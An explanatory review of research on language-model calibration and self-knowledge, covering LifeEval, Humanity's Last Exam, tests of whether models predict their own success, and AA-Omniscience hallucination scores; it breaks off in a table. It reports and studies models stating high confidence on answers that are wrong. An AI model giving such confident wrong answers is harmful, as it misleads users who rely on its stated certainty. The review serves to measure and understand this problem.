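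Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 make a fairer comparison, because under 1% of their responses contained strong evidence of memorised values. When the researchers kept only responses with no evidence of memorisation, the two models had coefficients of 0.18 and 0.26, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.99 for Claude Haiku 3. So reasoning models probably adjust their confidence better on this task, though recall may explain much of the best scores in the full results.

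### How far LifeEval generalises

LifeEval controls difficulty well, but the difficulty is unusual in two ways. Each question states its margin, so a one-year margin is obviously harder than a 20-year one. The uncertainty also comes from chance, since no amount of skill would let anyone reliably predict a stranger's age at death to within a year. By contrast, the wording of a hard chemistry question may give no hint of its difficulty, and a model that gets it wrong fails because it lacks knowledge or ability.

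LifeEval's questions are about American mortality, so a model could answer them perfectly without any knowledge of its own limits. A bad result is also ambiguous, because a model that states 80% for a one-year margin may just be poor at probability.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence on LifeEval was within half a point of its accuracy, and its hard-easy coefficient was only 0.09. On the true-or-false trivia, where no cue like a stated margin reveals the difficulty, it gave 99% confidence and was right 85% of the time. A model can respond almost perfectly to difficulty that it can read in the question and still miss difficulty that comes from gaps in its own knowledge. The slope of 0.56 may therefore make these models look better than they are, and their confidence could well respond less to difficulty on ordinary questions.

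### Asking for confidence without an answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology exam questions at high-school, college and expert level. The difficulty of these questions does come from gaps in knowledge and skill. When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with each answer, its calibration error was 3 points on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, and 49 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right.

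The educational labels only roughly matched how difficult the questions were for the models. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 49% of high-school physics questions right and 52% of college ones. Overall, the models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did in Moore and Healy's experiments. But Xu and colleagues could not obtain the questions from those experiments, so part of the contrast may come from using different questions.

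They then tried separating confidence from answering, a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. The model sees ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. In a separate request, it answers the same ten. This makes the estimate a form of in-advance confidence. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, the calibration error fell from 27 points to 15 for Llama 3, from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 23 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58% reduction, but its column of averages has the Claude and GPT-4o figures the wrong way round. The correct reduction for GPT-4o is 43%.)

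Part of this improvement could come from judging questions in groups of ten instead of one at a time. A fairer baseline is another tested method, in which the model answers ten questions and estimates its score in the same reply. That method's average error was 25 points for Llama 3, 39 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 18 for GPT-4o, so leaving out the answers still reduced the error for all three models.

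The benefit was largest on the hardest questions. On expert physics, Claude 3 Sonnet's error fell from 56 points to 17. But on college biology, which the models found easy, the error rose from 4 points to 17 for Claude and from 1 to 17 for Llama 3. A method that lowered confidence on everything would have much the same effect. Only GPT-4o's confidence began to track difficulty noticeably more closely. The other two models still gave roughly the same confidence whatever their accuracy, but at a lower level.

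Xu and colleagues suggest that models default to a standard confidence figure because producing an answer dominates their processing, but they did not test this explanation. They did find that models told to answer as an expert were more confident than models told to answer as a layman but about equally accurate, so stated confidence depends at least partly on the role the model is playing.

### Weak models or hard questions?

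Studies that report a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models often mix two questions. The first is whether a single model is more overconfident on the subjects where it does worse. The second is whether weaker models are more overconfident than stronger ones on the same test. Only the first question bears directly on the limit of a model's ability. Models also differ in their training and in how they tend to use a confidence scale, so a weak model might be overconfident for reasons unrelated to its weakness.

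*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reports that models are more overconfident in programming languages where they perform worse, and that weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, are more overconfident than stronger ones, such as GPT-4o.

The statistics for the comparison between models are unreliable. The paper reports identical correlations and p-values for its six models and its 37 languages. With only six models, even a perfect rank correlation would have a p-value of about 0.003, so the reported value of 0.00000002 can't be correct for the models. The paper also ranks the languages by popularity, which could have provided a measure of difficulty independent of the models' scores. But the table correlates those rankings only with confidence, not overconfidence, so it doesn't show whether rarity makes models overconfident.

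*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) compared four models, giving each one 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 got 23.3% of its answers right, though its stated confidence was 95.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest gap of the four, with 86.0% stated confidence and 75.4% accuracy. Ghosh and Panday conclude that the poorest performers are the most overconfident.

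That conclusion depends heavily on Kimi K2, whose scores are hard to believe. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks one of four endings for a passage. Guessing would give about 25%, and a model that simply didn't know the answers wouldn't score so far below that over 1,500 questions. Most likely, the scoring program failed to read many of its answers. Of the other three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, but it was more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5.

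Some of the confidence scores recorded for Claude Haiku 4.5 must be wrong. Ghosh and Panday cite the scores' wide spread, a standard deviation of 41.0, as a sign that the model adjusted well to difficulty. But scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 86 can't have a standard deviation above about 35.

Given that caution, results for a single model on different tests are more useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 93% of the questions correctly on ARC, a school science test, and 46% on TriviaQA, a trivia test, but its confidence fell only from 94% to 88%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 92% to 60% between the same tests, while its confidence stayed at 99.9%. Both slopes are well below the 0.56 from LifeEval, which fits the suspicion that models respond less to difficulty that isn't apparent from the question.

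### A report of good calibration

*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025), by contrast, describes current models as well calibrated. Godoy gave 20 models 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, using three different prompts, and collected 270,900 responses. Each response included the model's confidence and its rating of the question's difficulty, both from 0 to 10. Responses in the most confident group were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell. Models were also less confident on questions they rated harder.

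Godoy's results conflict less with the other studies than they appear to. Michael and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with confidence, and it can rise steadily even when the slope is well below 1. Godoy reports neither calibration error nor average overconfidence. Most of the questions were fairly easy for the models, which averaged 81% accuracy, so accuracy above 90% on the most confident responses is only a modest improvement. Confidence was also linked to rated difficulty, but the models reported both, so the two could agree and both be wrong.

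Godoy reports accuracy for each exam but not confidence, so we can't tell whether confidence fell as much as accuracy on the harder exams. Average accuracy was 86% on ENEM, the national exam, and 61% on the entrance exam for IME, a military engineering institute. If confidence had also fallen by about 25 points, that would have been strong evidence against the hard-easy effect.

### Humanity's Last Exam

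The best-known evidence that models are overconfident at the limit of their ability comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test designed to be at that limit. It contains 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects, and the paper found that the leading models had both low accuracy and poor calibration. Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the test gives accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points for models at the launch. The leaderboard uses root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

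These launch figures look worse than the models' general calibration because the organisers accepted a short-answer question for review only if several leading models had failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. A test made from the other 20 would show 80% confidence and no right answers, an overconfidence of 80 points. The launch results do still show that models made many errors with high confidence.

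By August 2025, the most accurate model on an earlier version of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50 points. On the latest version, updated to September 2026, the leader has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39 points. The error has fallen a lot since the launch, but higher accuracy could lower it without any improvement in self-knowledge. A model that stated 94% confidence on every question would have an error of 89 points at 5% accuracy and 39 points at 55%. Newer models also were not used to select the original questions, so the filter should exaggerate their overconfidence less.

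Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, showed that a lower calibration error can be misleading. The error of o3 was 34 points, far below the 83 of its predecessor o1, but not significantly different from the 36 they got by replacing o3's stated confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100. Its confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole scale, with no clear relation to whether its answers were right. The other models they tested did considerably worse than random confidence.

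They also gave four OpenAI models GSM8K, a set of simple math problems that all four almost always solve. They requested confidence in the same way for these very easy questions as for the very hard ones, so the two can be compared directly.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy / confidence | GSM8K: accuracy / confidence | Fall in confidence per 10-point fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20% / 55% | 97% / 84% | 3.8 points |
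| o4-mini | 18% / 77% | 97% / 99% | 2.8 points |
| o1 | 8% / 93% | 96% / 100% | 0.8 points |
| o3-mini | 13% / 96% | 96% / 100% | 0.5 points |

All four models were more confident on the easy problems, but in every case the response was weaker than the 5.6 points from LifeEval. o3 was the least overconfident model on the hard test and the only one clearly underconfident on the easy one, so part of its improvement on Humanity's Last Exam came from lower confidence in general. Its confidence also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its average confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 points to 9, although it never gave the explanation.

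Random confidence is a useful yardstick for the newest results as well. At accuracy a, confidence drawn evenly from 0 to 100% has a root-mean-square error of about

√(1/12 + (0.5 − a)²)

which is 29 points when a is 54.8%. The current leader's 39 is worse than that. It would have been better calibrated with random numbers.

Some of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Scale Labs expects leading models to reach a "noise ceiling", where mistakes in the questions and answer key limit their scores. A model that gives a correct answer confidently but is marked wrong looks overconfident. The Center for AI Safety, which created the test with Scale, maintains a corrected version called HLE-Rolling for this reason.

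Faulty questions can't explain why models with similar accuracy on the same very hard test can state very different levels of confidence, though. The second and third models on the latest leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the model with the larger error as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 44% accuracy with an error of 38. A model with about 46% accuracy would get an error of about 51 by stating 97% confidence every time, whereas an error of 20 requires much lower confidence, probably averaging no more than about two thirds.

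## Can a model tell which of the hard questions it will get right?

A model that is overconfident on hard questions may still be more confident on the ones it will get right than on the ones it will get wrong. Testing this requires questions that the model could plausibly get right or wrong, because almost any signal can separate trivial questions from hopeless ones.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, covering general facts, academic subjects, contracts, scientific code, and mathematics at competition and olympiad level. Each model said yes or no once per question, before attempting to answer. The general facts came from SQuAD, a reading test, but the researchers removed the passages that contain the answers, so the models had to rely on memory. They use "individuated metacognition"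 to mean a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question, without attempting it, beyond what a signal shared by all models can explain.

### One scale of difficulty

Suppose all models judge a question's difficulty from the same signs and differ only in how cautious they are about predicting success. A cautious model might predict success on the 300 questions that look easiest, and a less cautious one on those 300 and 500 more. Whenever the two disagreed, the less cautious model would be the one predicting success.

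To see how close the models come to this pattern, Moran and Whiting treated each yes or no as a hidden continuous score that either passes a threshold or doesn't. They then looked for a single number per question that would account for as much of the models' behaviour as possible:

model m says yes to question i when λₘ × easeᵢ + noise > tₘ

Here easeᵢ is how easy the question looks, λₘ is how closely the model's judgement follows easeᵢ, and tₘ is the model's caution. On SQuAD, this one factor explained about 55% of the variance in the hidden scores. In a similar analysis of which answers were right, a single factor explained about 68%. So the models largely agreed on which fact questions looked hard, and they largely got the same questions wrong. For mathematics and code, the method's assumptions did not hold, and the researchers treat those factors as exploratory.

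Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, which covers an earlier stage with 19 models, adds an experiment on Mistral-7B, a small model not among the 19. The researchers found a direction in its internal activations that separated yes from no. By pushing the activations along that direction by different amounts, they reproduced each of the 19 models' answers with roughly 80% agreement. That agreement is less impressive for models that nearly always say yes, because a program that always said yes would match them too.

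### Comparing models two at a time

Models that judge questions on a shared scale may also have some private knowledge of their own abilities. To test this, Moran and Whiting compared every pair of models to see whether the more confident one did better. If the models' judgements reflect their own abilities, model A should be right more often than model B on questions that A predicts it will get right and B predicts it will get wrong.

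They measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath, the olympiad problems. Even these small correlations could arise without self-knowledge. If stronger models also say yes more often, confidence and accuracy will tend to rise together across models, even if no model can tell which questions it will get right. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench, the competition problems.

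A τ near zero could mean that confidence is worthless, but it could also mean something else. With P for success and C for confidence, the covariance of the two differences is

cov(P_A − P_B, C_A − C_B) = cov(P_A, C_A) + cov(P_B, C_B) − cov(P_A, C_B) − cov(P_B, C_A)

The terms with a plus sign measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own success, and those with a minus sign measure how well it predicts the other model's. They cancel if A's confidence predicts B's success as well as it predicts A's. To check for this cancellation, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each judgement with its own outcome. This removes the terms with a minus sign, and τ rose well above its value before shuffling. The models' confidence therefore carried information about the questions rather than about the models themselves.

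The paper's title therefore means less than it may seem to. The test finds no sign of knowledge specific to one model, but knowing which questions are hard for models in general still helps a model's user, because the model will fail many of those questions too.

### Removing the easy and the hopeless questions

A general sense of which questions are hard would help a model little at the limit of its ability if it covered only very easy and very hard questions. Moran and Whiting scored each question on how easy the models judged it and how easy it proved. On SQuAD, the two scores had a correlation of 0.591. When the researchers kept only the questions that divided the models, where between 10% and 90% of them said yes and between 10% and 90% were right, the correlation fell to 0.230. It fell from 0.431 to 0.075 on OmniMath and from 0.376 to 0.189 on MMLU-Pro, the academic questions. The researchers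 conclude that the models' sense of difficulty matches real difficulty mainly where all models agree.

But cutting off the extremes lowers almost any correlation. Suppose the two SQuAD scores follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a correlation of 0.591, and we keep only the questions within one standard deviation of the average on both. About half the questions remain, and their correlation is about 0.24, although the underlying relation hasn't changed. The same cut would lower 0.431 to about 0.15 and 0.376 to about 0.12. The actual drop was larger than this on OmniMath and smaller on MMLU-Pro.

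So the fall doesn't show that the models judge difficulty worse in the middle of the range than at its ends. It would be stronger evidence of this if the filter had removed few questions, but the paper is unclear about how many were removed. It reports that 1,015 SQuAD questions remained after filtering, but elsewhere gives the size of the original sample as 1,000.

The lower correlation still matters in practice. At 0.230, the models' shared estimate of difficulty explains only about 5% of the variation in real difficulty among questions that some models get right and others get wrong. Someone who gives a model only questions like these will get little help from its confidence, whatever the statistical reason for the low correlation.

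### Better predictors than the model's own judgement

A single yes or no is a crude measure of confidence. A model may answer yes whether its confidence is 55% or 95%, and the pairwise test then records no difference between the two cases. Moran and Whiting partly addressed this by asking a few models the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the replies, and using the share of yeses as a graded measure of confidence. The table compares the AUROC of this measure with that of two other predictors of the same model's success.

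| Questions | Model | Its own 20 judgements | Average of all models | Text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

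The average of all the models' single judgements beat the model's own repeated judgements everywhere except on MMLU-Pro, where the two were level. A model could have private knowledge about itself and still lose to the average, because averaging 20 judgements cancels many individual errors. A better test would be whether adding the model's own judgement to the average improves the prediction.

The text features were simple counts, such as the number of hedging words, digits and sentences, taken from the question and from the reasoning the model wrote before its yes or no. A small classifier using them beat the model's own judgements on three of the six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, LegalBench and MathBench. The researchers infer that the reasoning contains signs of trouble that the final yes or no doesn't reflect. But the classifier had the advantage of learning from the model's graded answers to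 other questions, while the model had no access to its own results. On LegalBench, a classifier using only features of the question scored 0.66.

None of the models in the table is recent. The researchers chose models with typical accuracy and confidence, and collected all their data between February and April 2026. Even the newest models in the wider study, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are well behind today's best. Some SQuAD questions may also be ambiguous without their passages. Success on those depends on guessing what the question writer meant, and self-knowledge wouldn't help a model predict whether it will guess correctly.

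### Solving the problem before judging it

MathBench was the exception to the pairwise result. Its average τ was 0.072, and this didn't shrink when the researchers compared models of equal accuracy. At first sight, this suggested that each model could predict which problems it was relatively good at.

The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which one model had special training in reasoning and the other didn't. The median τ in those pairs was 0.129, while pairs of models of the same type showed no significant relation. When asked only whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting detected this with a rough rule that flagged replies with at least three of five features, such as mathematical notation, numbered steps or more than 120 words.

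They define metacognition as judging an ability without using it, so they don't count this. It is harder to exclude under a definition that concerns only performance. People usually find out whether they still know a poem by heart by trying to recite it, and this gives them real knowledge about themselves.

However, a judgement made after an attempt is after-the-fact confidence, even though the question asked for a forecast. It takes about as much computation as doing the work, so it can't help anyone decide whether to give a model a long coding task. The lack of a significant relation between two reasoning models also suggests that a model may be able to use an attempt to judge whether it reached an answer, but not whether the answer is right. Alternatively, two good reasoning models may differ on too few of these problems for the test to detect a relation.

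### Holding difficulty constant

Stated confidence looks considerably better when models give it after answering and on a graded scale. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine benchmarks. For each model, they measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other three had solved it. When they compared right and wrong answers only between questions of the same difficulty, stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74.

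On the six benchmarks that didn't involve agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), the average was 0.75 without the control and 0.71 with it. Difficulty for other models therefore accounted for only a small part of the discrimination. The largest drop was on olympiad problems, from 0.85 to 0.75, and there was no drop on MMLU-Pro.

This is the best evidence against the view that confidence reflects only shared difficulty, but the control for difficulty is coarse. The three other models' attempts can sort questions into only four levels, and questions within a level still differ a good deal in difficulty. The comparison also includes questions that all three other models solved, many of which were probably easy for the fourth as well, so it doesn't isolate the questions at the limit of a model's ability.

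The strictest control for question difficulty is to compare several answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times, always with a certainty of 1, and the second right once, always with a certainty of 0. Over all 20 answers the AUROC is 0.9, but for each question separately it is 0.5, because certainty differs between the two questions but not between right and wrong answers to the same question.

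One study tested five open reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, using four measures of certainty based on token probabilities and averaged over the whole response. For every model, all four measures were better at identifying the questions the model usually got right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

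These results are compatible. A model's confidence can reflect how hard a question is for that model, including difficulty that other models don't share, yet be of little use for predicting whether a particular attempt succeeded. The results also concern different signals, namely token certainty averaged over a long response and the confidence a model states when asked. Still, a model's answer probabilities do carry some information about individual answers. In two visual tasks where the experimenters set the difficulty exactly, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding these probabilities to the known difficulty raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.970 and from 0.908 to 0.922.

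*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that discrimination declines towards the limit. It compares seven models on questions in English and in African languages. In the African languages, accuracy was lower and the AUROC was about 0.22 lower. Discarding right English answers at random until the accuracies matched did not change the AUROC gap, so the smaller share of right answers didn't cause it. Across ten levels of question difficulty, the gap in AUROC closely followed the gap in accuracy (r = 0.86) and was near zero where accuracy was equal. In English too, confidence was poor at separating right from wrong answers to the hard questions. These results are consistent with discrimination weakening gradually as questions get harder.

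*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models on the MMLU test, found evidence to the contrary. Within a model, accuracy in a subject area was not correlated with AUROC in that area (r = 0.01). However, subject areas are a poor measure of difficulty, and the strongest models made so few errors on this test that their AUROCs by area are unreliable. The differences between models were much clearer. Gemma 3 1B, with 39% accuracy, had an AUROC of 0.50, while Claude Opus 4.6, with 95%, had 0.81.

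### Does a model know itself better than outsiders do?

If models have private knowledge of themselves, each should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking models for simple facts about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply to a prompt would be, without letting them write the reply. Without training on this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48.5% of the time on new sets of prompts, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 31.8% of the time. When the two models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%.

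In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with additional training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier. But models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hint or follow-up question would change their answer.

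*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in training data or in what they learn easily. If each model predicts itself better than the other does, the reason can't be that one is just the better predictor, but each could still find its own habits the easiest to learn. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a benchmark built to separate self-modelling from such alternatives, and reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, though how much varies by model and task.

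Predicting success is harder than predicting behaviour. To predict the second character of its answer, a model might work out the answer internally and read the character off, but whether the answer is right depends on facts outside the model. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, but Llama gets about 78% of such questions right, so predicting success every time would have scored about as well. A stronger result shows that much of what can be learned about one model's failures can be learned from other models. A small model trained on the records of eight models predicted each one's success better than predictors trained on one model at a time, with an average gain of 0.041 in AUROC.

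Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether the activations of three small open models carry information about their own success beyond a question's general difficulty. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations or from those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, the two kinds of probe did about equally well, but any two models both succeeded or both failed on 75% to 80% of questions, which could hide such information. The researchers therefore also tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where general difficulty is of little use for predicting success. On these questions, the model's own activations gave a small but consistent advantage for facts and none for mathematics.

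That advantage seems small. The gains they report imply that probes on a model's own activations had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on fact questions that one model got right and another got wrong, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on all fact questions. Kadavath and colleagues also found a small gap between two models in 2022. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's own information gave a modest advantage after answering, too. When they estimated a model's chances from another model's record of past successes and failures instead of its own, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six benchmarks.

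### Failures on questions people find easy

All these tests use questions that look hard, at least to models. The 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are easy for most people. They form 136 families of four close variants, such as counting the mugs without steam in slightly different pictures. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on one try, but an average of only 86% of families when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63% between the same two measures.

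The best models' failures must cluster on particular questions, because a model with an independent 3% chance of failing each attempt would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six of its recorded attempts. The other half came from questions it got right only some of the time, which puts them at the limit of its ability.

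Knowing what kinds of task it is good at would give a model little warning of these errors. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of questions, it usually had trouble with exactly one of the four variants and solved the other three every time. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, although the researchers had checked that it followed the same logic as the rest. Something therefore makes these variants hard for many models, but people can't easily see it in the question, and nobody has shown that models can.

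The researchers didn't ask the models how confident they were, but used another model to look for expressions of doubt in the wrong answers. It found doubt in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check the right answers, so we don't know whether these models hedge more when they are wrong.

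## Do models recognise the facts they never learned?

A model can't work out facts such as birthdays, so it must learn them from its training text. Long-tail facts, which rarely appear in that text, are therefore at or beyond the limit of a model's ability. Researchers can count how often a fact appears, which gives them a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's scores.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of trivia questions right when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. Since rare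 facts might also be harder for other reasons, the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of these documents. Its accuracy fell on the corresponding questions.

For *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by how often people view its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a version of GPT-3 got 19% right, and GPT-J, which is roughly thirty times smaller, got 16%. Size helped much more on popular subjects. The researchers also tried searching for information only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold, and otherwise letting the model answer from memory. For GPT-3 this worked better than searching every time, because search results sometimes misled the model about things it already knew.

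That rule uses page views to flag facts a model may not know. A model with good self-knowledge would flag them itself, by becoming less confident or declining to answer more often as facts become rarer.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*. As facts became less popular, models' confidence fell along with their accuracy, but they also became worse at judging whether they were right. How often the subject and the answer appear together was a better guide than the popularity of either one. Combining the models' confidence with these popularity measures made predictions of which answers were right about 5% more accurate on average, so confidence alone didn't capture all the useful information in those measures.

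*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises one of the more direct results on abstention, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The questions concerned facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, a reasonable way to find obscure subjects. The model replied "Unsure" to 55.2% of them and gave wrong answers to 12.1%, which leaves about 33% right. It declined about four in five of the questions it didn't answer correctly. That is far from a collapse in its ability to recognise what it doesn't know, although the figures don't show how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

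### How AA-Omniscience works

The most widely reported test of abstention is *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science, and doesn't measure popularity. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, then revises or removes any that are ambiguous. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system also tries the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set is hard enough.

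Models answer from memory, with no search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

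If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets zero. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer in the remaining cases.

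A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The instructions suggest a higher threshold. A model that is 60% sure would raise its expected score by answering, but it could reasonably decline because 60% might not count as "confident". The net score therefore depends partly on how a model interprets that word.

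In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score of 36 models, at 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 at high reasoning tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate, at 16%, but its hallucination rate was only 26%.

A model can have a much lower hallucination rate than another without giving more reliable answers. Haiku's rate was about a third of GPT-5's. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or 49% of the whole test. Haiku got 16% right and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, or 22% of the test. So when GPT-5 gave an answer that was plainly right or wrong, it was right 44% of the time (39 out of 88), while Haiku was right 42% of the time (16 out of 38).

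### The scores in December 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and 79% accuracy. The top accuracy has doubled in a year on harder questions, so the best model can now recall many facts that no model could in 2025.

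The two figures for Fable 5.2 also give its error rate. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 79 − 67 = 12% of its responses are wrong. It fails to give a correct answer to 100 − 79 = 21% of the questions, and its hallucination rate is therefore

12 / 21 ≈ 57%

The true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%, because the published scores are whole numbers. Even the best-informed model in the test gives a wrong answer more than half the time when it doesn't have the right one.

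The lowest rates on the leaderboard are about 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. The third lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures to compare four of the larger models, although some of the numbers below are calculated from the others.

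| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 11% | 54 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 96% |

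Per hundred questions, Fable 5.2 gives 31 more right answers than Argon and 10 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice unless an error does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may well be the case in law or medicine. The net score puts Fable far ahead because it gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which favours models that guess.

The hallucination rate is also measured on a different set of questions for each model. For Fable 5.2, it covers only the 21% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. The model probably has partial or misleading information about many of these, because it knows so much of the rest. For Argon, the rate covers 52% of the test, which must include many questions about which the model knows almost nothing. Those should be easier to recognise as unknown.

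### Why a low rate can come from a policy of declining

Suppose again that a model has perfect self-knowledge and that its chances of being right on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If it answers only when its chance is above a threshold t, it gets a share (1 − t²)/2 of all questions right and (1 − t)²/2 wrong. Changing the threshold alone can therefore produce almost any hallucination rate.

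| Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always answers) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 20% | 25 |
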